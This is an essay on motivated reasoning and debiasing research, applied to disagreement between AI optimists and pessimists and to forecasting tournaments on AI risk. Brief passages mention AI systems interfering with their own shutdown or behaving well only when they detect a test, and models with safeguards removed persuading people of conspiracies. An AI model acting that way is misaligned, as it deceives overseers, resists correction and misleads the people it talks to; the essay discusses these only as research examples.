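The more numerate students became both less biased and more accurate. The less numerate students also became less biased, but only because they got nearly everything wrong, regardless of which side it helped. Tests of interventions should therefore measure accuracy as well as bias. The result needs to be replicated with more people, including conservatives. About a third of the numerate students who compared readings said they had become suspicious about the study's purpose, which may have made them more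 careful.

Reading more about both sides seems to do less. In the immigration experiment by Connor and colleagues, participants' worldviews still mattered after they had either searched the internet or used a website that pairs articles with rebuttals. Because everyone did some research, the experiment can't show whether the research helped a little. Technical problems with the website also make the comparison between the two methods hard to trust.

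### Changing what people want

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to care about accuracy. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Democrats and Republicans about facts that favoured one party, such as how the economy had done under a particular president. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. When people were also paid for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80 percent.

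The experiment shows that payment changes what people report, but it can't show that payment makes them judge new evidence any better. The 80 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how much bias payment removed. Some participants may have known the right answer and given the wrong one to cheer for their party when nothing was at stake. Others may have had no real belief.

Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*. Across four experiments, 3,364 Americans judged whether political headlines were true. Paying people for accuracy reduced partisan bias by about 30 percent, mainly because they became more willing to believe true headlines that favored the other party. Paying people to identify headlines their political allies would like made them less accurate. Motives therefore affect these judgments,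 but most of the bias remained when people were paid for accuracy. Bias also persisted in Thaler's experiment, which rewarded honest answers.

Another way to reduce the motive is to make an unwelcome conclusion less threatening. In self-affirmation, people write about a value that matters to them and has nothing to do with the dispute, such as friendship. Reminding them of their good qualities is meant to make it easier to accept being wrong about an issue like the death penalty. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) tested this in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*. In two studies, affirmed participants were more persuaded by evidence against their views on the death penalty. In a third, on abortion, they were more critical of someone who argued for their own side, and less confident in their own position. This last result is the most impressive, because if affirmation had merely made people more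 agreeable, they would have been less critical of their own side.

Self-affirmation has not held up well in politics. Cohen and other colleagues reported in 2007 that it worked only when people were thinking about their political identity or convictions. Nyhan and Reifler later found that it didn't consistently make people more willing to accept unwelcome facts. *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons, Farhart and colleagues, 2022) pooled separate studies by several research teams. The teams had used different versions of the exercise and measured opinions, factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and views of news sources, and they consistently found little effect. The original result may hold under narrow conditions, but writing a short essay about friendship is unlikely to make partisans fair-minded.

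Handling emotions better doesn't look like a remedy either. PsyPost's *Why voters reject opposing facts* reports three studies by the researcher Kiil. In the third, people who tended to accept unpleasant feelings favoured facts that suited their views as much as anyone else did. People who habitually reinterpreted situations to feel better were slightly less biased, the opposite of what the theory had predicted, but an earlier study had found no connection. These findings compare people with different habits, so they are only indirect evidence about what training would do.

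Kunda suspected that when people badly want a certain answer, having to justify their judgment might only help them defend it better. *Motivated reasoning and policy information* found a similar effect among elected politicians, who relied more on their existing attitudes and less on policy information when they had to justify how they evaluated it. The general public was less resistant to this intervention. Politicians have a lot of practice at defending positions, so being asked for reasons may have led them to do so out of habit.

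### Showing people how little they know

People often think they understand a policy until they have to explain it. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked participants to explain, step by step, how policies such as a carbon trading scheme would produce their effects. Participants then said they understood the policies less well than they had thought, and they took more moderate positions. People who listed reasons for their opinion instead did not become more moderate.

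The finding that explaining policies moderates people's positions was appealing because it offered an easy way to reduce extremism without argument. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to replicate it in three preregistered studies with 306, 405 and 343 participants, reported in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*. Explaining the policies again made people less sure that they understood them. But their positions were as extreme as before, they favoured their own political side as much as before, and none of the key effects was statistically reliable.

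The failure is informative because participants did discover that they knew less than they had thought. This had no detectable effect on what they wanted the government to do. Someone can have only a vague idea of how carbon trading works and still be sure that polluters should pay. So overconfidence about details is probably not why most political opinions persist.

### Giving people better evidence

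Most experiments give everyone the same evidence, which may not address a particular reader's objections. To avoid this problem, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, responding to the reasons each person had given. A person who thought the World Trade Center must have been blown up because jet fuel can't melt steel could learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. A comparison group talked to the model about something unrelated.

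Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and about a quarter of the believers ended up on the doubting side of the scale. The effect was just as large two months later. No other intervention described here has such good evidence that its effect lasts. Most tests of considering the opposite, comparing rival readings, payment and self-affirmation took place within a single session, so nobody knows whether people would still judge evidence more fairly a week later.

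The follow-ups suggest that the conversations persuade people mainly through facts. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same three researchers varied the model's instructions, and the effect largely disappeared when the model had to persuade people without using facts or evidence. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about as well, so people were not just deferring to a machine they considered neutral.

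On ordinary political issues, the effects fade more. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models persuaded about 77,000 British adults across 707 issues. Roughly 40 percent of the persuasive effect remained after a month. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but the methods that made them most persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

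In a more worrying 2026 follow-up, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. With the model's safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. A standard version had similar effects, but telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies.

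These conversations are a powerful way to change beliefs, and they show that people with strong convictions can respond to evidence, but not that anyone became less biased. A man who gives up a theory about the World Trade Center may examine the next unwelcome argument as harshly as before. The conversation brings him closer to the truth only if the model is right.

People respond to an argument's tone as well as its content. As described earlier, vitriolic arguments written by a language model can polarize people, but *The Fairest Test* reports that bland ones made people less certain and weakened their attitudes. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* found that a hostile setting makes partisans resist evidence they would otherwise accept.

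Another use of AI is to rewrite partisan news in more neutral language. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested this in two studies. In the second study, but not the first, the rewriting made human readers more receptive to articles from the other side. Readers who distrusted the media benefited most, perhaps because they had expected worse. Strong partisans were neither more nor less affected than others. When a language model simulated the readers, it overestimated the effect and wrongly predicted that people who trusted the media would benefit most, so such simulations are a poor substitute for testing people.

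### Judging the method before the result

Readers who judge a study before its results are known can't mark it down for its conclusion. In *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, 662 people rated the quality of two studies of violent video games, one that found harmful effects and one that found none. People who already believed the games were harmful gave the study that found harm 4.71 and the other 3.21, while skeptics gave the study that found harm 3.36 and the other 4.15.

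The study randomly assigns 200 teenagers to play a violent or a peaceful game for 20 minutes. Afterwards, each can punish an opponent with a blast of noise, and the researchers measure how loud a blast they choose. The two readers see this description with the result removed. They discuss the short playing time, the odd measure of aggression and the flaws they can't see, and write down two numbers:

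- If violent games do make people more aggressive, a study like this has a 60 percent chance of reporting it.
- If they don't, it has a 10 percent chance of reporting it anyway.

These numbers determine how much weight each result should carry. A report of more aggression has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of harm (60 ÷ 10). A report of no difference has a ratio of 2.25 against it (90 ÷ 40). If the believer starts at 80 percent, she will rise to 96 if the study finds more aggression and fall to 64 if it doesn't. The skeptic, who starts at 20 percent, will rise to 60 or fall to 10.

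They open the envelope and learn that the study found no difference. The believer now feels that a blast of noise is a silly measure of aggression, and that the study had only a 20 percent chance of detecting real harm. If she used that figure, her confidence would fall only to 78 percent. But she had already judged the noise measure an hour ago, when she didn't know which side it would help. If she had used the 20 percent figure then, a finding of more aggression would have raised her confidence to only 89 percent instead of 96.

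Without the written numbers, she could use the generous figure for good news and the harsh one for bad, and end at 96 or 78 percent. She thought the two results were equally likely, so before any data were collected she could expect to end at 87 percent on average, higher than she started. With one fixed standard, the average is exactly 80. The skeptic has the same temptation if the study finds more aggression. He might decide that the researchers had so many ways to score the noise that they had a 40 percent chance of a false alarm, which would leave him at 27 percent instead of 60.

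Blind judging still leaves room for the reasonable suspicion that a surprising result came from a hidden flaw, and both readers allowed for hidden flaws in their numbers. They also still disagree widely. After the null result, the believer is at 64 percent and the skeptic at 10, so the gap between them has narrowed only from 60 points to 54. But blind judging has removed the part of their disagreement that would have come from shifting standards.

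Some scientific journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers decide whether to accept a paper based on its question and methods, before the researchers collect the data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports. Researchers may save riskier ideas for registered reports, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Ordinary readers can seldom judge a study's methods before learning its result, because headlines and abstracts reveal it. They can ask someone else to remove the result or, failing that, imagine the opposite one.

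### Committing in advance

A person can also say beforehand how a fact would change her opinion. Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tested this on 2,000 Americans across nine issues, with facts that favoured different sides. One fact was that, according to NASA, 19 of the past 20 years had been the hottest on record. Another was that 26.4 percent of people shot and killed by police over five years were black, a share that most people, especially Democrats, had overestimated.

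After guessing the figure, some participants gave their opinion on a related question without learning the true figure. Others learned it first. A third group saw several possible figures, including the true one, and said what they would think if each were correct. This third group predicted that the true figure would change their opinions by a meaningful amount. But the people who learned it had much the same opinions as those who didn't. People resisted the figure mainly when it went against their politics.

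People may have exaggerated their open-mindedness because answering the same question for three different figures in a row made them feel they should vary their answers. This would explain some of the gap between what people said they would do and what others did, but it less easily explains why the gap was larger when the facts were unwelcome.

The people who had answered hypothetically later learned the true figure too. They largely kept to their predictions on the exact question they had been asked, and showed little or no bias on it, but on a closely related question they were almost as biased as people who had made no prediction. For example, saying how the police figure would affect their view of whether the police are systemically racist did little to constrain what people then thought about cutting police budgets.

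A week later, bias had increased on the question covered by the commitment too, although it was still weaker there than on the other question. Commitment therefore reduces bias only on the question it covers, and the effect fades, perhaps because people forget what they said. A written record might help them remember, but it wouldn't reduce bias on other questions unless people also listed every opinion that the evidence ought to affect.

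### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposed views design or carry out a study together under agreed rules. They don't have to be impartial, because the method makes use of how good people are at finding flaws in evidence that might go against them. Each side has a reason to examine the design before the results come in, and supporters of one theory are unlikely to accept a measure that favours the other. In the study of political rigidity by Bowes and colleagues, for instance, only one measure remained after the rivals raised their objections.

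Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 researchers from 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 from 13 projects answered. Most said the work was harder than an ordinary project, mainly because agreeing on methods took so long. But serious conflicts were rare, most thought the result was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse. All but two said they would do it again, including nine who would do so only in the right circumstances.

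Only about 34 percent of the researchers said that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, while 24 percent said that nobody had and 41 percent said it was complicated. Five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough. Nobody said that the results favoured the other side. Some of these projects must have supported one theory more than the other, so the researchers whose theory did worse either didn't answer or didn't think it had done worse. Isch and colleagues mention both possibilities and add that many results were mixed.

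Misinformation researchers disagreed about whether reminding people to think about accuracy improves what Republicans share online. Martel, Rathje and colleagues (2024) brought the two camps together to analyse 21 experiments with almost 28,000 participants. The results supported a weaker version of each camp's claim. The reminders helped Republicans in all 70 versions of the analysis, as one camp had argued, but in half of the versions they helped Republicans reliably less than Democrats, as the other camp had argued.

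These verdicts come from people who had finished, or nearly finished, a collaboration, and few people report on collaborations that collapse. Participants advised choosing open-minded opponents, but needing such opponents limits how widely the method can work. They also recommended a neutral arbiter and a written agreement about methods and predictions. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which condition was which. Isch and colleagues suggest combining these projects with registered reports, because journals that want striking findings may otherwise reject a careful but undramatic result.

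Finding opponents and agreeing on a design takes a lot of effort, and language models may be able to do some of the work. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used them in a dispute about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. The models extracted each camp's claims from the published exchange, identified where the claims conflicted, and proposed experiments. The researchers refined these proposals into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' own communities.

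People overestimated the share of minority faces, and by more when the same group was also a minority where they lived. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses. Most of the researchers in the survey described less movement than this, but this was one dispute over a question that an experiment could settle fairly directly. Mellers and colleagues didn't run the same dispute without the models, so it isn't clear how much the models contributed. It is also unclear how well the method would work when the decisive evidence is years away, as it is for the adversarial collaborations on AI risk.

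## What the findings predict about AI optimists and pessimists

AI optimists think advanced AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, while AI pessimists think the chance is substantial. Decisive evidence about AI risk may not arrive for years, and Kunda's theory predicts that wishes influence people most when the evidence is ambiguous. The experiments' predictions about each group depend on which conclusion that group wants.

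Almost nobody wants a catastrophe. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. They found that the optimist Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, treat human extinction as equally unacceptable. The few exceptions include people who think we should let smarter beings win, a view Yampolskiy lists among the objections to worrying about AI.

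If people resist conclusions they would hate to be true, both AI optimists and pessimists should resist pessimistic arguments. Pessimists would then hold their view despite what they want, like the Trump supporters who expected Clinton to win. According to PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, most people first respond to the idea that AI could wipe out humanity with ridicule, denial and disbelief. This is weak evidence that people resist the idea because they don't want it to be true, since PauseAI campaigns to halt AI development and people also ridicule claims they merely find improbable.

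But people can also want to have been right. Someone who has spent her career building AI would like to hear that it is beneficial. Someone who has spent her career warning about AI could lose grants, standing and perhaps friends if the danger turned out to be small, so she can dread a catastrophe and still dislike an argument that there won't be one. Given these motives, the findings predict that each camp will resist the other's arguments.

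### The motives each camp sees in the other

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on deep learning, has described such a motive in himself. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he says he read a book on the dangers of AI in about 2019 and understood its arguments, but kept "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures and found some. Within two months he was impressed, and he soon cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. He thinks the risk was hard to accept because accepting it meant questioning the value of his work.

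Disconfirmation bias could lead someone to look for ChatGPT's failures, but so might simply believing that human-level AI was a century away. Bengio also wrote this after changing his mind, when his old view may have looked more motivated than it had been.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues that AI researchers and companies will find it hard to accept that AI may be unsafe because their reputation, funding and stock options depend on developing it. He compares them to tobacco and oil companies. He also cites a suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth, which could affect even people with no money in AI. The tobacco comparison is apt only if AI is dangerous, which optimists dispute.

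Critics make similar charges against pessimists. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed "propaganda money" for Americans' distrust of AI. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who says a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy, the largest of these donors, replied that it supports nonpartisan work and also wants to realize AI's benefits. In a critical position paper, AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, at $336 million.

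These sums show that people can make a living by warning about AI, as many more do by building it. Donors and companies both tend to choose people who already agree with them, so the sums aren't evidence that money changed anyone's mind.

The heads of AI companies are harder to classify as optimists or pessimists, because they sell AI and also warn about it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that their talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while the executives get rich. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes two other suspicions: that the warnings advertise how powerful the products are, and that they encourage rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

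Alexander answers by looking at people who gave the same warnings without these motives. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk in 2013, before he worked in tech. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI to warn about AI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. This is good evidence that the worry did not start as a sales pitch, but people can also want to protect a reputation or a long-held belief. Alexander also mentions that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. Applying the same test to LeCun would require knowing what he thought about the risk before he had the company.

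### Four predictions

If the two camps behave like the people in the earlier experiments, optimists should spend longer reading a pessimistic argument than an equally good optimistic one, and write more objections to it. Pessimists should do the reverse. The prediction about reading time is less certain, since Taber and Lodge found a clear difference only among students who knew a lot or felt strongly. People who follow the AI debate closely may also recognize an argument and quickly dismiss it with a rebuttal they already know.

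Each camp will probably also notice flaws mainly in studies whose conclusions it dislikes. Suppose one study reports that an AI system interfered with its own shutdown during a test, and another reports that a system never did. An optimist will probably ask whether the instructions pushed the first system towards interfering. A pessimist will probably ask whether the second system behaved well only because it had detected the test. Both questions are good, but each applies to the other study too. Instructions can push a system towards good behaviour, and a system that detects a test may interfere because it treats the test as a game. Optimists are less likely to think of the first possibility, and pessimists the second, because each counts against the study that camp likes.

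Both camps are likely to keep asking for another test when they dislike the results. Optimists will want to see an alarming result repeated in a more realistic setting, and pessimists will want a harder test after a reassuring one. As with the cholesterol readings, retesting misleads people most if they forget the results they didn't like.

Some of these demands will be reasonable, because one kind of mistake can do more harm than another. Bengio recounts that in 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed about how to be cautious about a nuclear chain reaction, which Fermi thought was about 10 percent likely. To Fermi, caution meant playing the possibility down, while to Szilard it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Two people can agree on a probability and still disagree about what caution requires. A pessimist who wants ten clean tests before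 a company releases a system may think that a mistake would be very harmful. She is biased if nine clean tests don't make her any less worried.

Finally, when both camps see the same evidence, they should usually move in the same direction, but the gap between them can still widen. Suppose an optimist gives catastrophe a 2 percent chance, a pessimist gives it 50 percent, and both see alarming evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If both judge it correctly, the optimist rises to 6 percent and the pessimist to 75, so the gap grows from 48 points to 69. Equally strong reassuring evidence would shrink it to 24 points. Researchers testing whether evidence has backfired therefore need to check which way each camp moved, not just whether the gap grew.

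Backfire is most likely when an argument comes with an insult, as in the experiment with vitriolic messages. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) describes the online debate as increasingly tribal, with each side calling the other names such as "doomer" and "accelerationist".

### How the length of an argument matters

Edwards and Smith used arguments with a single premise, but arguments about AI risk are usually longer. Koçak and colleagues examined 1,943 conclusions on various AI topics and found a median of five premises per conclusion. In 76 percent of cases, the speaker left at least one premise unstated.

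A longer argument gives a reader more to object to. For example, if a casual reader has a 20 percent chance of finding an objection to each premise, independently of the others, he will find at least one objection to a five-premise argument 67 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A hostile reader with a 50 percent chance per premise will find at least one 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

| Premises | Casual reader finds an objection | Hostile reader finds an objection | Average number of objections (casual, hostile) |
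|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 0.2, 0.5 |
| 5 | 67% | 97% | 1.0, 2.5 |
| 10 | 89% | 99.9% | 2.0, 5.0 |

Most casual readers will find something wrong with a five-premise argument, and hostile readers almost always will. With ten premises, the two groups are about equally likely to object, but hostile readers still raise more objections. Experiments on long arguments should therefore count objections. These predictions rest on assumed numbers that have not been tested, and real readers may stop at the first flaw they find.

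Length gives optimists little advantage. In the podcast arguments, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. With the same assumptions, the extra premises raise a casual reader's chance of finding an objection to a pessimistic argument by only about 2 percentage points. A long optimistic argument is as exposed to objections as a long pessimistic one. LeCun's case, for example, includes the premises that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as an attacking AI, that it will block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and that no company will keep a breakthrough to itself for long.

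How much an objection weakens an argument depends on how the premises fit together. Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, says that doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and fail if any one contingency fails. If an argument needs five premises and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 59 percent. Yampolskiy replies in effect that there are many routes to dangerous AI, so a weakness in one doesn't make people safe. With two independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 83 percent. An optimist then has to show that every route fails, which may take a long argument of its own. LeCun's argument also has several routes to its conclusion, so an objection to one doesn't refute the others.

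Finding an objection doesn't show that a premise is false. If each of five premises has a 90 percent chance of being true, then on average the argument contains 0.5 false premises, but the hostile reader raises 2.5 objections. At least four-fifths of her objections are therefore to true premises. She may still be right to reject the conclusion, but not because she found so many objections.

### Wishes or different priors

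The two camps could also judge each other's evidence harshly just because they start from different priors, like the doubter and the believer.

Koçak and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. They found that optimists and pessimists disagreed about existential risk mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about what causes what, and much less over current facts or values. People with such different forecasts would likely trust different studies. But the analysis covers only what people said on a podcast, and wishes may have influenced the forecasts.

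Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. If company salaries and stock options were the main cause of the disagreement, academics should have been closer to the safety researchers. Industry respondents were also the least likely to agree that safety work often wastes time, though they might seem to have the most reason to. But only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and academics also have AI careers to protect. The experts who worried least also knew the least about the ideas in safety research. They may not know the arguments that would worry them, or they may have found those arguments too implausible to study.

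Counting readers' objections and timing their reading can't settle whether their skepticism is motivated, because a person who finds a conclusion improbable also has a reason to look for a mistake. The next table lists observations that would help more.

| Observation | If wishes cause the difference | If fair use of priors causes it |
|---|---|---|
| People guess a figure that matters to the debate, then get a message of unknown reliability saying the truth is higher or lower | They trust messages that suit their camp more | They trust both messages equally |
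| People rate a study's described methods before and after learning its result | Ratings fall when the result is unwelcome | Ratings stay the same, though people may suspect hidden flaws |
| Pessimists with no career or friendships at stake see reassuring evidence | They accept it readily | They trust it less than alarming evidence |
| People gain or lose a stake in the answer for reasons unrelated to their views | Their judgments change | Their judgments stay the same |

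The messages would work as in Thaler's experiment. The question might be how often a company's AI system broke its rules in safety tests.

Pessimists without a personal stake are a useful group to test because, like the man who feared for his heart, they hope their belief is false. Even this test isn't perfect, since they could doubt good news out of fear, as in twisted self-deception.

People who change jobs are less informative than they may seem. Kokotajlo was already worried when he left OpenAI, so his views after leaving can't show how his salary had affected them. It would be better to study people who lost their jobs because their company closed.

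Researchers could also test whether people apply one standard to both camps' arguments. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, gave people one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence. They separately measured how well people told sound arguments from unsound ones and how readily they called any argument sound. In the first experiment, beliefs didn't predict how well people told the two kinds apart, but people were more willing to call an argument sound if they believed its claim. The same method, used with sound and unsound arguments from both sides of the AI debate, could show whether each camp misses flaws in its own arguments or just holds them to a lower standard. It wouldn't show whether belief or desire lowered the standard.

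### What a motive does and doesn't show

Even clear proof that someone has a motive wouldn't refute their argument. Tobacco companies were wrong about cigarettes because smoking causes cancer, which scientists learned by studying smokers rather than the companies' finances. Much of the funding for AI safety comes from the effective altruism movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the movement, told Roytburg that wealthy people's agreement that AI is a serious risk "isn't an argument against it".

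The two camps' charges of biased motives can't both refute the views they target. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, accuses industry insiders of promoting attacks on people who warn about AI, and concedes that many groups spreading those warnings are also well funded. If having a motive made a view false, both camps would be wrong, which is impossible because the chance of a catastrophe must be either substantial or not.

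Motives matter when people have to take someone's word. Suppose an engineer would call a system safe 90 percent of the time if it were safe and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. His assurance then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If his job would lead him to call it safe 90 percent of the time in either case, the ratio is 1, and his assurance isn't evidence of either safety or danger. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight, which is why Kokotajlo's warning is more informative than a press release. For the same reason, reassurance from someone who raises money by warning about AI would be especially informative.

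People are also poor judges of who is biased. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students how prone they were to eight biases, including biased assimilation. On a nine-point scale, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. In another study, 79 of 91 students rated themselves better than their average classmate on traits such as objectivity. After reading that most people overrate themselves in this way, only 24 percent of the 79 admitted they might have.

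In a third study, pairs of students took a test of social intelligence and got scores that the experimenters had assigned at random. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the low scorer rated the test less valid than the high scorer did. The students thought their partner's opinion of the test was more influenced by the score than their own was. Nearly all of this difference came from high scorers, who thought their partners were making excuses. Doubting bad news looked more biased than believing good news, although the scores were equally meaningless. In the AI debate, people could likewise be quicker to suspect bias in someone who rejects an unwelcome argument than in someone who accepts a welcome one too easily.

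FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2021 replication in which people considered themselves much less biased than others (Cohen's d = 1.00). The entry records the outcome as mixed because people also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, which the students in the original study had not done.

Scientific training doesn't seem to remove people's blind spot for their own bias. In the survey reported in *Biases in ecological research*, scientists thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than other studies in their field. The gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career scientists. Senior scientists may be more careful, but they can't all be more careful than their colleagues.

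Some participants in the AI debate acknowledge that motivated reasoning could affect their own judgment. Bengio asks people on both sides, including himself, to look for the emotions behind their certainty. Meindertsma and Ivanov, two self-described doomers, begin their discussion of why people dismiss AI risk with a warning that their own view makes them prone to notice wishful thinking in others.

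Such warnings may help if they make people judge both sides at the same time. *Bias in bias recognition* (Wang and Jeon, 2020) reports three large studies in which people generally saw more bias in others than in themselves, but this gap faded when they predicted their own and other people's reactions together. An optimist who suspects that a pessimist's salary explains her views could therefore ask at the same time whether his own salary explains his, and the pessimist could do the same.

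## What happened when people with opposed views of AI risk exchanged arguments

The studies that come closest to testing these predictions recorded people's opinions before and after they argued about AI risk or heard a case for one side. None timed how long people spent on unwelcome arguments or counted their objections, so the studies can't show disconfirmation bias directly. They mostly show how far opinions moved. People with settled views hardly changed them. They may have resisted good arguments, but they may also have heard the arguments before or found them weak for good reasons.

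### The 2022 forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events a year or two ahead, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants first forecast alone and then discussed their forecasts online within their own group, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes. The superforecasters and experts worked together only later. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, so they paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

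According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

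The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting over a week for feedback, reading hastily written notes, and arguing in comment threads with people they knew only by username. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that dividing people into experts and superforecasters had encouraged tribal stubbornness.

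### Were participants looking for confirmation?

Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation. They argue that Bayesians who weighed the evidence carefully should have influenced each other, but people who looked for evidence that confirmed their views might not have, especially on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong soon. Two other results fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long range.

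Differing priors could also explain much of this. If a superforecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 0.4 percent chance and then hears new arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of danger, her estimate should rise only to 0.8 percent. She can take the arguments fully into account and still seem to have hardly changed her mind. If participants already knew the arguments, or if the two sides' arguments cancelled out, their estimates shouldn't have changed at all.

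It is more surprising that the superforecasters weren't influenced by the disagreement itself, since worry among well-informed people is normally some evidence of danger. But a superforecaster might reply that people who study extinction mostly chose the subject because they were already worried. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. If such people would be just as worried without a real danger, their worry isn't evidence of one (it has a likelihood ratio of 1).

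The difference between long-range and short-range forecasts could also have arisen without bias. Many of the short-range questions about AI asked how fast it would improve. Two people can agree about that but disagree about whether a much more capable system would turn against humans, which becomes important only later. Their long-range forecasts would then differ greatly even if neither had searched for evidence to confirm their own view.

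Extreme optimism is also harder to notice than extreme pessimism when people answer in percentages. If the typical estimate is 1 percent, someone who says 50 percent is obviously an outlier. Someone who says 0.01 percent is less than one percentage point from the typical estimate, even though both people's odds differ from the typical odds by a factor of about 100.

Pessimists who mostly talk to other pessimists would overestimate how worried other people are, even without any wish to be right. The tournament also found that participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This doesn't show that the lower estimates are more accurate, because anyone with a typical opinion can predict others' forecasts well by assuming that others share it.

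A stronger test would give everyone the same question and tell a random half that their answers would later be graded in public. If the account by Karger and colleagues is right, the people who expected no grading should give more extreme answers. Even that result might not show a directional motive, because people also return to evidence for an answer they have already chosen even when they have no stake in which answer is right.

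### Eight weeks of argument about AI alone

In April and May 2023, the institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration that addressed some of the complaints about the tournament's format. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

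Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The table shows each group's median answers.

| | Skeptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
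| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of a severe bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap between the groups' estimates of AI risk for 2100 shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. In terms of odds, the concerned participants' estimate was 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. The discussion seems to have caused little of this change, because many participants attributed their changes to something else. Some drift toward milder answers was also likely even without discussion, because the organisers had chosen people who strongly disagreed.

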